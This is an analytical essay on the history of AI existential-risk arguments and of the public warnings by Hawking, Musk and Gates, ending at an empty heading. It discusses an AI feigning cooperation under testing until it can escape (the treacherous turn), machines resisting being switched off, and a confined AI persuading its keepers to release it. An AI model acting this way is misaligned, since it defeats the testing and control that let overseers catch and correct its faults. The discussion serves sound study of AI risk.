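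Russell and three Berkeley colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2016: leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. Say a robot is considering an action that has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it first lets her decide, and she switches it off whenever the action would harm her, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better by letting her use the switch because it learns from her decision whether the action would harm her. The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain what she wants, and it shrinks if she often makes mistakes.

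"We can always turn it off" is therefore a weak reassurance about a capable machine that maximises a fixed goal, but it is much stronger as a claim about engineering, since people may be able to design machines that accept being stopped. Omohundro himself had seen no evidence that designing safe goals is extremely hard.

The arguments above also assume that the machine behaves as a maximiser. Omohundro drew on economics to argue that it would. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A theorem in economics shows that an agent avoids such exploitable patterns only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some single quantity. Omohundro expected a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself to remove its own inconsistencies until it behaved this way. Bostrom was less sure,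 because an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses money only if a clever bookmaker exploits them, and it may save effort by not correcting them.

This is probably the weakest point in the case. The theorem describes a perfectly consistent agent but does not show that a useful machine has to become one. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which makes it harder to argue that AI will remain a passive tool. But an agent that finishes a long task and stops is very different from one that would take apart the planet for a better result.

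### Saying what we want

If a machine will pursue a goal effectively, it is important that the goal be right. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter, distinguished two ways of getting it wrong. In a philosophical failure, people build what they meant to build, but it turns out to be bad. In a technical failure, the program doesn't do what its programmers think it does.

He illustrated technical failure with a story he admitted might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It makes no mistakes on photographs the researchers had held back for testing, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

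A dispute followed with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 he had proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness the machines' basic motive. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard wrote that the example showed someone "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth". He argued that a superintelligence would tell a smile from a smiley face at least as well as people do.

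Yudkowsky replied in the essay *Magical Categories* that the training examples alone cannot determine what the machine learns. If they include three smiling people, some frowns, some cats and a boat, "human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit the labels perfectly. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises, and nobody thought to include the borderline cases that matter, such as a molecular smiley face.

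Hibbard turned out to be closer to right about recognition. Today's language models can explain the difference between a happy person and a drawing of a smile without being given a rule for it. But a system can understand what people want without having that as its goal. Yudkowsky also argued that perfect recognition would not be enough. A weak machine whose goal is to produce human smiles will get them by pleasing its programmers, but a very powerful one could get more by wiring people's faces into a permanent grin.

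Russell gave a more general reason in *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a November 2014 essay. When a system optimises a goal that mentions only some of the things that can vary, it will often push the others to extreme values, and some of those may be things we care about. The paperclip goal mentions only clips, not air, rivers or people. The owners could add "without harming anyone", but then they must decide whether harm includes putting a rival factory out of business or taking a one-in-a-million risk with a city. At a 2016 conference, Yudkowsky compared AI that runs amok to the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life, as Conn (2016) reported in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*.

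### Good behaviour as evidence

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a story, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, about why the obvious precaution of testing a machine somewhere safe and releasing it only if it behaves might fail. Over some decades, driverless vehicles and military drones become smarter and have fewer accidents, and everybody concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a general machine intelligence, test it in isolation and find that it becomes more cooperative as it improves. After critics have wrongly predicted disaster many times, the researchers release the machine and it turns on them.

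Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. The paperclip machine shows why it might happen. If its chance of escape is below 10%, the best way for it to make paperclips is to do what its owners ask. Its record would be spotless until its chances improved enough, and a patient machine would wait longer if it expected them to improve further. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) had made the same point more briefly.

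A treacherous turn can also happen without any deceit or change of goal. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this more effectively.

John Danaher, a legal philosopher who went through the book on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), saw a problem with this reasoning. If a dangerous AI and a safe one behave identically until it is too late, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Someone might even have already built a dangerous AI that is hiding its abilities. Danaher suspected that Bostrom, who reasons in probabilities, would want to discount the danger as evidence of safety accumulated, but could not find where Bostrom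 said so.

The better a dangerous machine could pretend to be safe, the less good behaviour should reassure us. Suppose we initially think a machine is equally likely to be safe or treacherous. If a treacherous one would give itself away in one test out of ten, it has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of passing 30 independent tests, and after 30 passes the probability that the machine is treacherous also falls to about 4%. If a treacherous one would never give itself away, the probability stays at 50%. Danaher's objection therefore has most force for the weaker systems that come first. They are likely to make mistakes, and researchers can learn from these what deception looks like before anyone builds a system that never makes them. Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone once such a system could be built.

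### Whether anyone could correct a mistake

The argument that people must solve the control problem before building a superintelligence depends on how quickly and how far a machine could surpass them. Bostrom's case for doom, as Danaher reconstructs it, includes the premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the whole future. In that case, people might have no chance to correct their first serious mistake, whereas engineers could learn from accidents with other dangerous technologies.

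François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2017 that the intelligence explosion would fizzle out. His main example was science, which uses exponentially more people and money but still advances at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky and colleagues had expected fast progress because by the time someone writes the right software, there may be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also doubted that humans are near the limit of intelligence, since we are the first species able to build a technological civilisation and possibly the least intelligent that could. That is a reason to think machines could far surpass us, but not necessarily that they would do so quickly. Diminishing returns would not make a badly designed machine safe, but they could give people years to notice its faults and would make it more likely that several AIs of similar ability keep one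 another in check. Bostrom acknowledged that rivals complicate his predictions in ways nobody fully understands.

The other objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. In a 2016 talk the web developer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Yudkowsky had answered people who said that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that guns had to be invented. Our ancestors had no great advantage in claws or teeth, but they came to dominate lions and wolves because they could invent things those animals could not. He also thought that the word "intelligence" misleads people by making them picture a clever professor, when persuading people and planning a campaign are mental skills too.

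Both of them have a point. People did invent the cat carrier, but it took thousands of years and a great many people, who had to mine metal and learn from failed attempts. A lone machine in a data centre would also need time and materials. It could more easily match the number of people, since Bostrom pointed out that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing once there is hardware to run it. He also thought that a superintelligence confined to typing messages might talk its keepers into releasing it, and he cited preliminary experimental evidence from role-playing sessions in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI and some volunteers agreed to let him out. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, so it is difficult to learn much from them. The objections about speed and power remain the strongest, because they could be right even if every earlier step in the argument is sound.

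Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky concluded that people should abandon AI. In 2003 Bostrom thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them against other dangers, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that any government could enforce a restrictive treaty, and proposed research on what they called Friendly AI, meaning AI with benevolent motives that survive self-improvement. They thought an AI's tendency to preserve its goals could help people if those goals were good. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he does not want to kill now, and a machine that started with good goals would have the same reason to keep them.

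### What 111 experts made of the argument

A decade after Bostrom's book, many people who worked on AI still did not know his terms. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and roughly ten of them safety researchers. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six of the results bear on the argument:

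| Statement | Share who agreed | Mean score, safety researchers | Mean score, academics | Mean score, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
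| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Field's summary gives the figure in the first row as 78%. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Wanting researchers to be concerned therefore did not always mean accepting the loudest warnings.

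The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off, and that developers should build AGI sooner. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation to emerge and wanted more caution. The experts disagreed over much the same premises as Omohundro and his audiences had, above all whether an advanced AI will have goals of its own.

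Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field summarizes this as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low, because 37% knew at least a little about it and the other 63% chose either "never heard of it" or "heard of it". Since 51% expected self-preservation drives, more people accepted the idea than knew its name.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among respondents who were familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% believed that future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety. The link is also weak, because familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts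 for only about 5% of the variation (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About 10% of the people he emailed replied, and those with strong views may have been the most likely to reply.

Field also tested whether reading the argument would change people's minds. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an excerpt from Russell's 2014 essay, Bill Joy's warning from 2000, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The 87 people who reached this stage rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not distinguish the shift from chance.

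## What Hawking, Musk and Gates said, 2014 to 2018

The people in Field's survey already worked on AI. The wider public encountered a much shorter version of the case for danger in 2014 and early 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates repeated parts of it. Four of their statements became famous: a newspaper article Hawking wrote with three other scientists, Musk's answer to a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hawking's interview with the BBC, and a few sentences Gates wrote on the discussion site Reddit. All but the article were short replies to questions, so they contain conclusions and images but little argument.

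### Hawking and three co-authors, May 2014

On 1 May 2014, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking asked in the British newspaper *The Independent* whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The headline named only Hawking, but he wrote the article with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both of MIT.

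Hawking and his co-authors argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than the human brain does, so human ability is not a natural limit. They credited I. J. Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and Vernor Vinge with the word "singularity". They warned that such machines might outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

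They complained that hardly anybody was preparing for superintelligent AI. They wrote that if an alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, we would not reply "OK, call us when you get here". They named four non-profit institutes as the only places doing much serious research on the problem, and asked what everyone else could do to improve the odds.

Three of the four authors could speak as experts on the claim about physics, and few scientists would dispute it, but it shows only that superhuman machines are possible. The four called an explosive transition "possible" and gave it no date, though they expected the achievements of the coming decades to dwarf self-driving cars and Siri. They also had a stake in the appeal. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as Moss (2014) noted on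 the university's philosophy pages. CSER was one of the four institutes, and Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute. The newspaper's notes on the authors didn't mention these ties.

### Musk on *Terminator*, nuclear weapons and demons

Musk began half in jest in June 2014, when he told the television channel CNBC that people should be careful with AI because "nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition", a line from Monty Python. He meant that the builders of the machines in *Terminator* had not expected what happened either. The interviewer suggested that people could escape to Mars, which Musk hopes to settle. According to Entis (2014), in *Elon Musk*, he answered seriously that the AI would "chase us there pretty quickly".

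Musk then read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced two of his tweets of 3 August. In one he recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the other he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, and it is not needed after that. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

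Musk's best-known remark came on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI, what he thought of it, and whether it was close to ready. Musk said that if he had to guess, our biggest existential threat was probably AI. He was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, "just to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". He then compared AI researchers to the man in stories who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and feels sure he can control the demon, which he said "doesn't work out".

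In Musk's demon story, an overconfident summoner takes precautions that fail. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, but Musk gave no reason why the precautions would fail. The image also brings back the malice that Bostrom and Steve Omohundro had worked to remove, since demons, unlike a paperclip machine, want to hurt people. Musk was guessing about the threat and was only "inclined" towards oversight, but Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, turned this into a call for an international regulatory framework.

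Musk did not say when he expected the danger, and he skipped the question about his own plans. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), by a reporter who attended the event, noted that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had already invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build a brain-like AI. Musk had explained in June that he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". The reporter added that Musk became so absorbed in the subject at MIT that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

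### Hawking's answer to the BBC

Hawking had a form of motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. In late 2014 he received a new system from Intel, with SwiftKey software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. When a BBC interviewer asked him about it, he said that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The BBC published his reply on 2 December in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

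He did not define "full" AI. Since he feared the creation of something that could "match or surpass humans", he seems to have meant AGI or better. His reasoning had three steps:

1. Once people develop such an AI, it will take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate.
2. People cannot keep up, because slow biological evolution limits them.
3. So the machines will supersede people.

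Hawking's argument is Good's intelligence explosion with a comparison to evolution added. The first step assumes that each redesign comes faster than the last, which Good had not shown either. The second is true of human bodies, but people have mostly advanced by building tools and institutions, which change much faster than genes. The third does not establish the headline's conclusion, because a species can be superseded without dying out, as Samuel Butler saw when he compared our future with that of the horse and the dog. To reach extinction, Hawking also needed a claim about what the machines would want, or what they would do to people while pursuing something else, and he made no such claim in the passages the BBC published.

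The same report carried a reply from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. He thought people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", and expected full AI within the next few decades. He could not say whether it would help us infinitely, ignore us or conceivably destroy us, but he was betting that it would be a positive force, so the two men disagreed mainly about how likely destruction was.

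### Gates on Reddit, and the reason he gave later

Gates had sounded relaxed about AI in May 2013, when a young man in an Australian television audience asked him whether it would ever surpass the human mind. According to Emerj's *All Bill Gates’ Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, Gates called this a solvable problem, put climate change ahead of it, and said that it would take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, 16 years away, so Gates's joke, taken literally, meant 2093 or later.

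By January 2015 Gates was more worried. He told the online magazine Backchannel that AI might replace workers too fast within 20 or 30 years, and that in the longer term a strong AI might control resources and have goals that conflict with ours. He placed himself closer to Musk and Bill Joy than to Google. Joy had wanted researchers to give up dangerous work, but Gates did not support this. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* quoted him as saying he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

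Gates made his famous statement on 28 January, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reported that a user called beastcoin asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect us by hiding information from the machines. Gates did not address encryption, but wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which should be positive if we managed it well. A few decades after that, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

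In other answers that day, Gates was cheerful about AI. Cosmos printed his forecast that computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and this proved right. He also described a project with Microsoft for a "Personal Agent" that would remember everything for its users and decide what deserved their attention.

Gates gave his reasons two months later, on 29 March 2015, when he and Musk appeared at the Boao Forum in China with Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu. He said evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm that runs on an extremely slow computer with little memory, and that people can pass data to one another only by talking, with "this funny mouth thing". He argued that a machine would therefore reach a superhuman level almost as soon as engineers ran the same algorithm on silicon.

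Unlike Hawking's argument, this one does not need a machine that redesigns itself. One good learning program on fast hardware would be enough, even if every improvement were harder to find than the last. The argument depends on engineers finding a program as good as the brain's and on chips running it faster than neurons can. Vinge had already raised a doubt about the chips.

Gates also said at Boao that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). He asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

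### Four warnings side by side

| | How the danger arises | When | What to do | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, May 2014 | Machines repeatedly improve their own design, and perhaps nobody can control them | No date, but the coming decades will bring much more than today's AI | Much more research on the risks | "Possible" |
| Musk, October 2014 | Makers wrongly believe that they can control what they create | No date | Some regulatory oversight | "If I had to guess" |
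| Hawking, December 2014 | AI redesigns itself faster and faster, and people evolve too slowly to compete | Once full AI exists | No proposal | "Could" end the human race, but "would" outpace people |
| Gates, January 2015 | Machines become intelligent enough to be a concern | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | No proposal, beyond managing the early stage well | Certain that there is cause for concern |

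The three men agreed on less than the press coverage suggested. Only Musk asked for regulation. Gates expected a good period before the dangerous one, while Hawking in December described a process that would get out of control as soon as it started. Only Hawking spoke directly of the end of the human race, though Musk's "existential threat" means much the same. Gates did not say what he feared would happen. His word "concern" can cover anything from extinction to a difficult decade for governments, which makes his statement the easiest of the four to accept.

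All three also spoke in AI's favour, and none of them wanted AI research to stop. Hawking and his co-authors thought AI might help end war, disease and poverty, and called its potential benefits huge. Musk said in a video that AI would probably help most with "drudgery", meaning boring mental work.

None of them had worked out the case for danger himself. Hawking took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, who is credited in the May article, and Russell was the only co-author who did AI research. Musk relied on Bostrom and Barrat. Gates pointed to Musk on Reddit and to Bostrom at Boao, and his comparison of the brain with a slow computer came from his background in software, not from his own research. Hawking and Musk also advised the same two institutes, CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Borrowing does not make an argument worse, but agreement among three people who have read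 the same book and listened to one another is weaker evidence than three independent judgements.

### The open letter and Musk's ten million dollars

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers to a hotel in Puerto Rico for a weekend, without journalists. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Musk and Bostrom as speakers in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the panel. The founders of DeepMind and Google's director of research helped organise the meeting.

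On 11 January, the institute released a four-paragraph open letter that was much milder than anything Musk or Hawking had said. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes steady progress in AI and huge potential benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. It recommends research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter itself does not mention superintelligence or extinction, or propose regulating AI or slowing it down. A longer attached document lists research topics.

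CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of release. Thousands more signed later. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro all signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories also includes Yann LeCun and Bill Hibbard, who both disputed parts of the case for danger. Gates is not on that list, though Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, is. A signature therefore shows that someone thought the research worth doing, but is weak evidence of whether they feared extinction. *Letter to the Editor*, the version printed in *AI Magazine* by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), names ten authors from AI research and companies. Hawking and Musk are not among them.

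Four days after the release, Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for safety research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quoted him as explaining that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. He had been saying so himself for months, but now he cited the researchers' authority.

Musk's donation paid for a grant competition, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes. The Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million of the donation in the first round, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, thought that too many good proposals would miss out and added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped it judge the applications. The competition funded 37 projects with roughly $7.2 million, averaging just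 under $200,000 each. Some worked on the problem that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described, for example by teaching machines to watch people and infer what they want. Others dealt with jobs, weapons, or making AI systems explain their decisions.

Open Philanthropy called this the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, but it had reservations. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the institute had advised finalists that small budgets were more likely to succeed. Deep learning, the method behind most of AI's later progress, was under-represented, and the research might turn out to be useless for the systems that people eventually build. The grants are still the clearest practical result of the warnings in these years. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, reported with evident pride that Gates called the programme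 "absolutely fantastic" at Boao.

### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

At Boao, Musk had compared AI with nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted "vastly more effort" to go into AI safety than into advancing AI. Nine months later, in December 2015, he and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would advance AI and share its findings with everyone. Its funders had promised $1 billion.

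In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, whom he had sued for turning the project towards profit. He traced the company to an argument with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and then a close friend. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for minding. "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit," he told the jury, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn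 him about AI".

This is Musk's recollection, given in a lawsuit, of a private conversation eleven years earlier, and OpenAI's side disputed his motives. Altman testified that Musk was the one who had wanted to control the company, according to DW (2026), and lawyers argued over how much safety had really mattered to him. The verdict did not settle his motives, because the jury found that Musk, who had contributed $38 million to OpenAI, had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Earlier evidence supports a safety motive better than his testimony does. He gave the demon speech and the Boao interview before OpenAI existed, and documents filed before the trial record that he and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google or Facebook. He may well have wanted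 both safety and control.

If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, founding a non-profit laboratory to do it in the open may be better than leaving it to one company. But another laboratory is also another competitor, and Vinge had argued that nobody could stop because of competition. Publishing everything is also a strange policy for something potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because careless and malicious people can read it too.

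### Later statements, 2015 to 2018

Musk became more insistent in 2017. That July he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation". Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) found the phrase in the British press that month. In 2014 Musk had only been inclined towards some oversight, but by July 2017 he was asking for "pro-active" regulation, so that governments would act before an accident. Soon afterwards he fell out publicly with Zuckerberg, his fellow investor in Vicarious. Musk's new company that year, Neuralink, develops devices that connect brains to computers. He presented it as an answer to the same danger, saying that the "existential risk is too high not to".

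Musk and Hawking also campaigned against weapons that choose their own targets. Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter in the summer of 2015 calling for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind, and Musk and 115 other specialists from 26 countries made a similar appeal in August 2017. Supporting a ban does not show that someone fears superintelligence, because these weapons could be terrible without being very intelligent, and somebody would have to choose to use them.

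Gates grew calmer about AI between 2016 and 2018. In January 2016 he said that machines might not share human goals, and that this was a risk to watch even if it was not pressing. That March a Reddit user asked him whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulating. He replied that he had not seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation", as Hutt (2016) reported in *Bill Gates on Reddit*. He said he shared their view that danger arises when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence. Hawking's BBC warning, however, was about machines that nobody controls. In June 2016 Gates called AI the "holy grail" of computing, but named human control of superintelligent machines as one of its two challenges, along with jobs. By January 2018 he was describing AI as "simply better software". In August 2026, however, he said that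 dealing with its risks should be "the world's top priority", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Hawking spoke about AI again in October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and in April 2017, by video to a technology conference in Beijing. The Chinese science site Zhishifenzi published the full text as *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech", 2017). He said that powerful AI would be "either the best thing, or the worst, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. He now named the problem of control, and said that simple ways of giving a machine a goal were not enough to solve it.

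Much of the speech repeats other people's words. Whole sentences come from the 2015 open letter, and the line about AI helping us infinitely, ignoring us or conceivably destroying us is almost word for word what Carpenter told the BBC in 2014. Hawking also paraphrased Carpenter's belief that people would stay in charge for a decently long time, attributed it to "others", and answered, "I am not so sure." He repeated his famous sentence about the end of the human race, this time giving "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons" as an example of how it might happen. That is a much more ordinary route to disaster than a machine that redesigns itself, and it suggests that he had no single scenario firmly in mind.

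Hawking later supplied the step missing from his BBC interview. In words that British newspapers were quoting by 2017, he said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". A superintelligent AI will be extremely good at achieving its goals, he argued, and if those differ from ours, "we're in trouble". This is a short version of Bostrom's argument, and it explains the case for danger better than anything Hawking said in 2014. It fits poorly with his Beijing speech, where he warned that AI might develop "a will of its own", because a machine can be dangerously competent at a goal that people gave it.

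Hawking died in March 2018. *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, a book drawn from his archive, was published that October. Its chapter on whether AI will outsmart us includes the point about competence.

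## How the press and Twitter carried the warnings, 2014 to 2018

Most people who learned of Hawking's warning in December 2014 probably read a few lines about it rather than watching the BBC interview. Several outlets took those lines from the same news agency, and the warning had changed a good deal by the time it reached readers.

### Hawking's sentence in the news

AI was only one of the subjects in the interview. Space Daily (2014) reprinted a report that the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent out on 3 December, the day after the broadcast. According to AFP, Hawking also asked internet companies to do more against criminals and terrorists, but worried that this could reduce people's freedom and privacy, and he explained why he was keeping his robotic voice. He said that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, then began his warning with "But I think".

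AFP's reporter added a film comparison to Hawking's warning, writing that he had said AI could rapidly evolve and overtake mankind, "a scenario like that envisaged in the 'Terminator' movies". Hawking does not mention *Terminator* in any of the quotations, but a reader could easily take the comparison to be his.

Other newspapers then edited AFP's report. China Daily's *Artificial intelligence 'could end human race'* (2014) has three short paragraphs. Its editors kept the *Terminator* comparison and the remark about AI's usefulness, but cut the speech software and Hawking's reason for being afraid, that AI would redesign itself faster than people can evolve. The South China Morning Post ran the report as *Stephen Hawking warns Terminator-style artificial intelligence could wipe out humankind* and added a still of Christian Bale in *Terminator Salvation*. Its headline attributed the AFP reporter's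 film comparison to Hawking.

Headline writers also dropped the word "full". Hawking had warned about "full artificial intelligence", which distinguished the machine he feared from the software he was using to speak. The technology site Silicon Republic (2014) put "Artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race" in quotation marks, as though he had said exactly that. The headlines in City A.M., a London business newspaper, and in the culture magazine Dazed (2014) also left out "full", as did the BBC's own. Dazed joked about the confusion, telling readers that they got on well with Siri now, but that in another hundred years she might be harvesting their grandchildren as fuel cells.

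Serious articles used the films too. Dowe (2014), in *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, written for the academic news site The Conversation, shared Hawking's concern and traced it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In 1967 Solomonoff had predicted that intelligent machines would arrive suddenly, with researchers going from no practical experience of them to having a very intelligent one within a month or so. Dowe thought computer systems could also get out of control without any conscious plan, if they became too fast to repair or even to turn off. An editor illustrated the article with Skynet's killing machines, and Dowe himself wanted scriptwriters and AI researchers to work out such scenarios together.

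| | Hawking's speech software | Present AI "very useful" | AI redesigns itself | Films and robots | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Daily (AFP) | Mentioned separately | Kept | Kept | *Terminator* | No |
| China Daily | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | *Terminator* | No |
| Silicon Republic | Kept, as the subject of the question | Dropped | Kept | *Terminator* | Yes |
| City A.M. | Kept, as the subject of the question | Dropped | Kept | "Robot revolution" | Yes |
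| Dazed | Mentioned separately | Kept | Kept | *Terminator*, *I, Robot* | Yes |
| Dowe | Mentioned separately | Dropped | Kept | *Terminator*, *Colossus*, *Westworld* | No |

Six reports are too few to represent the week's coverage, but only two of them mentioned that Hawking was answering a question about his speech software. Without that context, a passing answer looks like a planned announcement. Three of the six left out the benefits of AI. Hawking had given no date for full AI, and only Dazed came close to giving one, citing Nick Bostrom's view that superintelligence could doom mankind within a century. Five of the six mentioned *Terminator*.

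Some journalists included context that the first reports had cut. The Weather Network said AI was having a bad year for public relations, but also quoted the article Hawking had co-written in May, including the line that the potential benefits are "huge". On 6 December AFP published a longer story, *Artificial intelligence: Hawking's fears stir debate* (2014). It opened with HAL 9000, *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, then quoted specialists on both sides. Bostrom thought the threat was real but not immediate. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, expected full AI to take many decades and certainly not to arrive in his lifetime. Readers could now learn that the danger might be distant and that experts disputed it. According to the social amplification framework, though, a public dispute among experts can increase concern among people who are already afraid.

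### Gates and the list of three names

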